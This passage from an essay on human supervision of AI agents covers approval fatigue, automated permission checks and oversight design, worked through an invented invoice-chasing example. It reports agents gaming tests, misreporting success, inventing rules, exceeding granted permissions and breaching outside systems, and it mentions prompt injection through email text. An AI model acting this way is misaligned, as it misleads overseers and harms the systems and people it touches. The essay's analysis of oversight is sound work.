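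| Checks the result | Reading work she didn't do herself | Side effects that leave no trace in the result |

At ten seconds per decision, approving all 600 actions would take Patel 100 minutes, perhaps longer than sending the reminders from a template herself. Approving a plan takes five minutes, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who sees only a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in a later command. If she checks only the result, she might read 120 perfect emails without learning that the agent had uploaded the customer list to an outside website to format it. The same paper calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks for approval only after an irreversible act.

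The agent can also stop itself. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes triggers that let an agent run until it encounters sensitive data, an irreversible operation or a decision in which it has low confidence. This saves the supervisor's attention for the cases that need it, as long as the triggers detect them.

### Whether experienced users stop looking

Most evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programmers, who were the first to use them heavily. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time asked users by default to approve each action. A "turn" in these records lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

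| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Users may approve fewer of an agent's actions beforehand because they have grown complacent and stopped looking. Anthropic prefers another explanation, that users now monitor the work and step in when something goes wrong. It takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of "active monitoring".

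The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it seems. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing a request, and so has less need to interrupt. Users who switch to automatic approval may therefore interrupt more without correcting the agent any more often than before, and may even correct it less. The post also reports the trends in interruptions and automatic approval separately, so the people who interrupt may not be the ones who approve automatically. Some interruptions also aren't corrections. Across all users, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the first share holds for experienced users, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns. Anthropic adds that experienced users may be taking on harder tasks, which need more input.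 The Decoder, a technology news site, interpreted the same figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

A survey better tests whether people replace approval with other protection. If they do, those who give agents the most freedom should use more safeguards or review the remaining requests more closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about both and found no sign of either. Developers who granted more autonomy approved actions without close review more often in 48 of 77 comparisons, and none of the 110 comparisons between autonomy and safeguard use was statistically significant.

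The survey also shows that developers who carefully check an agent's code do not always check its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear of more incidents.

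These are self-reports, and Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered too quickly. In the same survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they rarely monitored the agents in real time. These users mostly gave their agents small tasks, which leave less to watch.

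### How much protection approval gave

Giving up human approval matters less if it wasn't protecting anyone. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. Most commands are safe and deserve approval, so that figure alone is little evidence of whether people would stop a dangerous one. To test this, a research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

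The testers stopped 13.6% of the 1,053 commands that should have been stopped. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Adding human approval to the automated check would have stopped only six more.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers worked in a practice environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and people may be more careful with their employer's database. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers from the start, which would exaggerate the decline. Even so, the catch rate was only 13.6%, so people could do much better at work and still miss most dangerous commands. Moving away from approving every action therefore looks sensible, but there is little evidence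 that people replace it with real monitoring.

Users seem to consider plans more carefully than single requests. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of single requests. Plans may be wrong more often, or users may normally revise a plan by rejecting it. Even so, a plan gives people something they can judge.

Writing rules in advance isn't an easy solution either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that users wrote blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the decision to an automated reviewer. People also explicitly approved most of the overreach that occurred.

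Some designers want agents to learn from their users when to ask for approval. *Hedwig* (2026) makes the reasonable point that developers often discover how much oversight they want only after working with an agent. But Salerno and colleagues conclude from their interviews and survey that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference. An agent that learned from approvals given out of fatigue would stop asking when the user was no longer reading its requests.

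### Trusting the plan, the tests or the summary

The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews put much of their effort into planning with the agent, and *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found the same. Afterwards, many treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done. One read the plan and the final result and said of the rest, "I don't care what it does in between." Another participant had seen agents on long jobs make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one, which is a good reason to care about the steps in between.

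Many also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although several pointed out that this depends on how good the tests are. It also depends on what the agent can see and change. In the experiments in *Building to the Test* (2026), agents that could run the tests while they worked passed them with a throwaway demo, and the software library they had been asked to build was unused or missing. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) warns that agents may modify their own tests. If the agent couldn't alter a test, passing it is good evidence of the behaviour it checks, but little evidence of anything else.

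An office task usually has no tests. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes a coding agent that worked in business software. The software rejected wrong field names but accepted breaches of company policy, and the agent almost always reported success, whether or not it had done the job correctly. In one case it invented a rule that damaged LED boards belong in the fridge. When Patel's agent reports "120 reminders sent", she can conclude that the mail system accepted 120 emails, but not that the right customers received them.

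Dhanorkar and colleagues reasonably defend these shortcuts as necessary, since nobody can follow everything an agent does. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites a developer whose output grew from a few hundred lines of code a week to between 10,000 and 20,000. Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, but the problem of volume is hardly unique to one company. It is more useful to ask how to make a shortcut safe. For example, if the mail system will send only to customers on the list that Patel approved, the plan accurately shows who gets an email, because the agent cannot depart from it.

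### Whether supervising wears down the supervisor

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation about industrial automation. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and loses track of the situation. The operator's skill and awareness have therefore faded when they are most needed, in the rare and difficult cases where the machine fails.

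The paper adds a step that is specific to AI. If a tired supervisor approves whatever reads smoothly, training on that approval could favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which would make the next supervisor's job harder. The paper presents this loop as a hypothesis.

The evidence for the rest concerns several kinds of decline. The testers who caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session may have been tired, and a break might have restored their attention. People can also lose touch with a particular piece of work. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* describes an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people finish a first task but left them understanding the code less. When these people later had to extend the code without the agent, they lost most of their advantage. Lasting loss of skill would be the most serious decline, and as evidence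 for it Mitchell and colleagues cite research on doctors who use AI in colonoscopies and on people who write essays with chatbots. Neither group was supervising an agent, so the claim that supervision erodes skill is plausible but not yet well tested.

Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The first is that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. The second is that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The first reason is better, because practice helps only if people find out when they were wrong. Patel will hear from a customer who gets an unjustified demand, but probably not from one the agent should have chased.

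### What an overseer needs

A person who watches an agent isn't necessarily overseeing it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. For that, the overseer has to understand when to act and have enough control to do it. They divide what this takes into human, technical and organisational factors, which for Patel come down to five conditions:

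| Condition | What Patel needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Experience of credit control, and of the mistakes this agent makes | A wrong reminder looks like a right one |
| Access | The ledger, the bank records and a full log | She has only the agent's account of its work |
| Time | Hours set aside for checking | She approves the list to clear her queue |
| Authority | The power to stop the agent and narrow its permissions | She sees the mistake and can't prevent it |
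| Motivation | Credit for finding errors, and no target for reminders sent | Clicking "approve" is the easiest way through the day |

Ruiz needed the same access, time and authority before she could fairly be held responsible for the invoice agent. Gaube and colleagues call responsibility without such means an illusion of control. But access and authority are of little use unless people also have a strong reason to look. The testers in Anthropic's experiment could read each command and refuse it with one click, yet they let most of the dangerous ones through.

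A person in one position also can't see every problem. Gaube and colleagues distinguish overseeing single outputs as they appear from overseeing the whole system over weeks. Patel can stop a wrong email, but somebody has to look at several months of records to notice that the agent keeps chasing customers whose banks format payment references differently.

### How each conception goes wrong

None of these researchers asked people whether they saw their agent as a tool or as a general intelligence, so the link between those beliefs and poor supervision is an inference, although it fits the mistakes people make.

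People who give a spreadsheet program access to a folder have no reason to fear that it will do something there they didn't ask for. Users who expect the same of an agent will see broad permissions as a harmless way to save time. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without asking for approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, it tried to assign a role with full administrative control. In another case, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, so Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Both times, Claude was pursuing the user's goal in a way the user would have refused, and an automated check blocked it.

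The general-intelligence conception makes people stop checking an agent's work, as they might with a colleague after months of good work. But a competent colleague knows which decisions to bring to a manager, and an agent may write just as well without knowing that. Supervisors defer most when they know least about the work. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a developer who had released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer hadn't known a month earlier. The developer had reviewed every line and said "they looked legit".

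Limited evidence also suggests that people carry one general attitude from task to task. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they granted, while differences between activities, such as testing and security work, explained 2.1%. Most of the variation remained unexplained, and some of it may come from developers who distinguish carefully between tasks. The same person can also make both mistakes, granting broad permissions because they think the agent is only software and then skipping the checks because they think it is highly intelligent.

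In 2026, agents run by their own developers exceeded their authorised scope on real systems. Mitchell and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had disclosed breaches of three organisations during misconfigured security tests. In response, OpenAI paused part of its training while it added safeguards. Anthropic said in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external security tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The news agency ANI reported in September that both companies had also committed to having outside evaluators work inside their organisations.

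### A set-up for chasing overdue invoices

In this invented example, Patel's company can start by reviewing what its agent's account can do. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching the control to the impact of each action, and preferring drafts and other reversible steps. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. The share is far higher for Patel's agent, because 120 of its 600 actions (20%) are emails to customers, which can't be reversed once sent.

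| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read the ledger, the bank records and past emails with customers | Allowed, without the ability to change them |
| Add a note to the ledger | Allowed, and the software keeps the earlier version |
| Send a standard reminder | Only to customers on the list Patel has approved |
| Offer a payment plan or mention legal action | The agent drafts it and Patel sends it |
| Cancel an invoice, change bank details, write to anyone else or use other websites | Impossible, because the account has no such access |

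The last row shouldn't depend on an instruction to the agent, because text hidden in a customer's email can steer an agent that reads it. If the agent has no ability to change bank details, the hidden text can't make it change them.

**Stopping points.** The agent stops three times at most in an ordinary week:

1. *Before any email goes out.* It lists the customers it proposes to chase, the amounts and the latest payment it found from each. The software moves invoices over £5,000, disputed invoices and customers who paid something in the past ten days to the top. Patel checks all of these, plus ten others chosen at random, for which she looks at the ledger before she sees the agent's proposal. She can remove or correct single entries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar option in Amazon's agent software, which hands control back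 so that a person can change a proposed action as well as accept or refuse it.
2. *After the first ten emails.* Patel reads them before the other 110 go out, because a fault in the template would affect every customer.
3. *When something unexpected happens.* The software halts the agent if it tries a blocked action, fails to log in, or has more than 150 customers on its list. The agent should also stop when a reply mentions a lawyer or a bankruptcy, but Patel shouldn't count on it to recognise every such case.

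This might take her half an hour, instead of the 100 minutes she would need to approve every action.

The company's software logs every file the agent opens, every change it makes (with the earlier value), every email and every blocked attempt. It also logs what Patel approved, what she changed and how long she took. It stores the agent's own summaries separately so that the finance manager can compare a few of them with the log each month. The comparison is useful only if the agent cannot edit the log.

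**Signs that supervision has become nominal.** Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking review times and disagreements, and planting known errors. The finance manager could look for these signs each month:

| Sign | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Patel misses three or more of five planted errors, such as a customer who has already paid | She is approving the list without checking it |
| The list gets longer but her review gets shorter | She may have run out of time or interest |
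| She has changed nothing for two months, while customers still complain about wrong reminders | Her agreement no longer depends on whether the agent is right |
| Nobody has opened the log or tried the stop button | The controls may not work when someone needs them |
| The agent has permissions that nobody remembers granting | Convenience is setting the rules |

Five planted errors a month are few, but enough for an alarm. Someone who normally catches 80% of errors would miss three or more of the five in only about 6% of months, while someone who catches 14%, as the testers did, would do so in about 98%. As with Ruiz's memos, the planted entries have to come off the list before any email goes out.

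These measurements are also a form of surveillance, and they are easy to game. If Patel's bonus depended on her review time, she could increase it by leaving the list open over lunch. The company should therefore use the measurements to fix the review process and keep them out of her appraisal. When the planted errors show that she is missing most mistakes, the agent goes back to drafting, and the finance manager finds out why. She may be getting 120 names at once at nine on a Monday morning, in which case splitting the list over three days would help more than telling her to concentrate.
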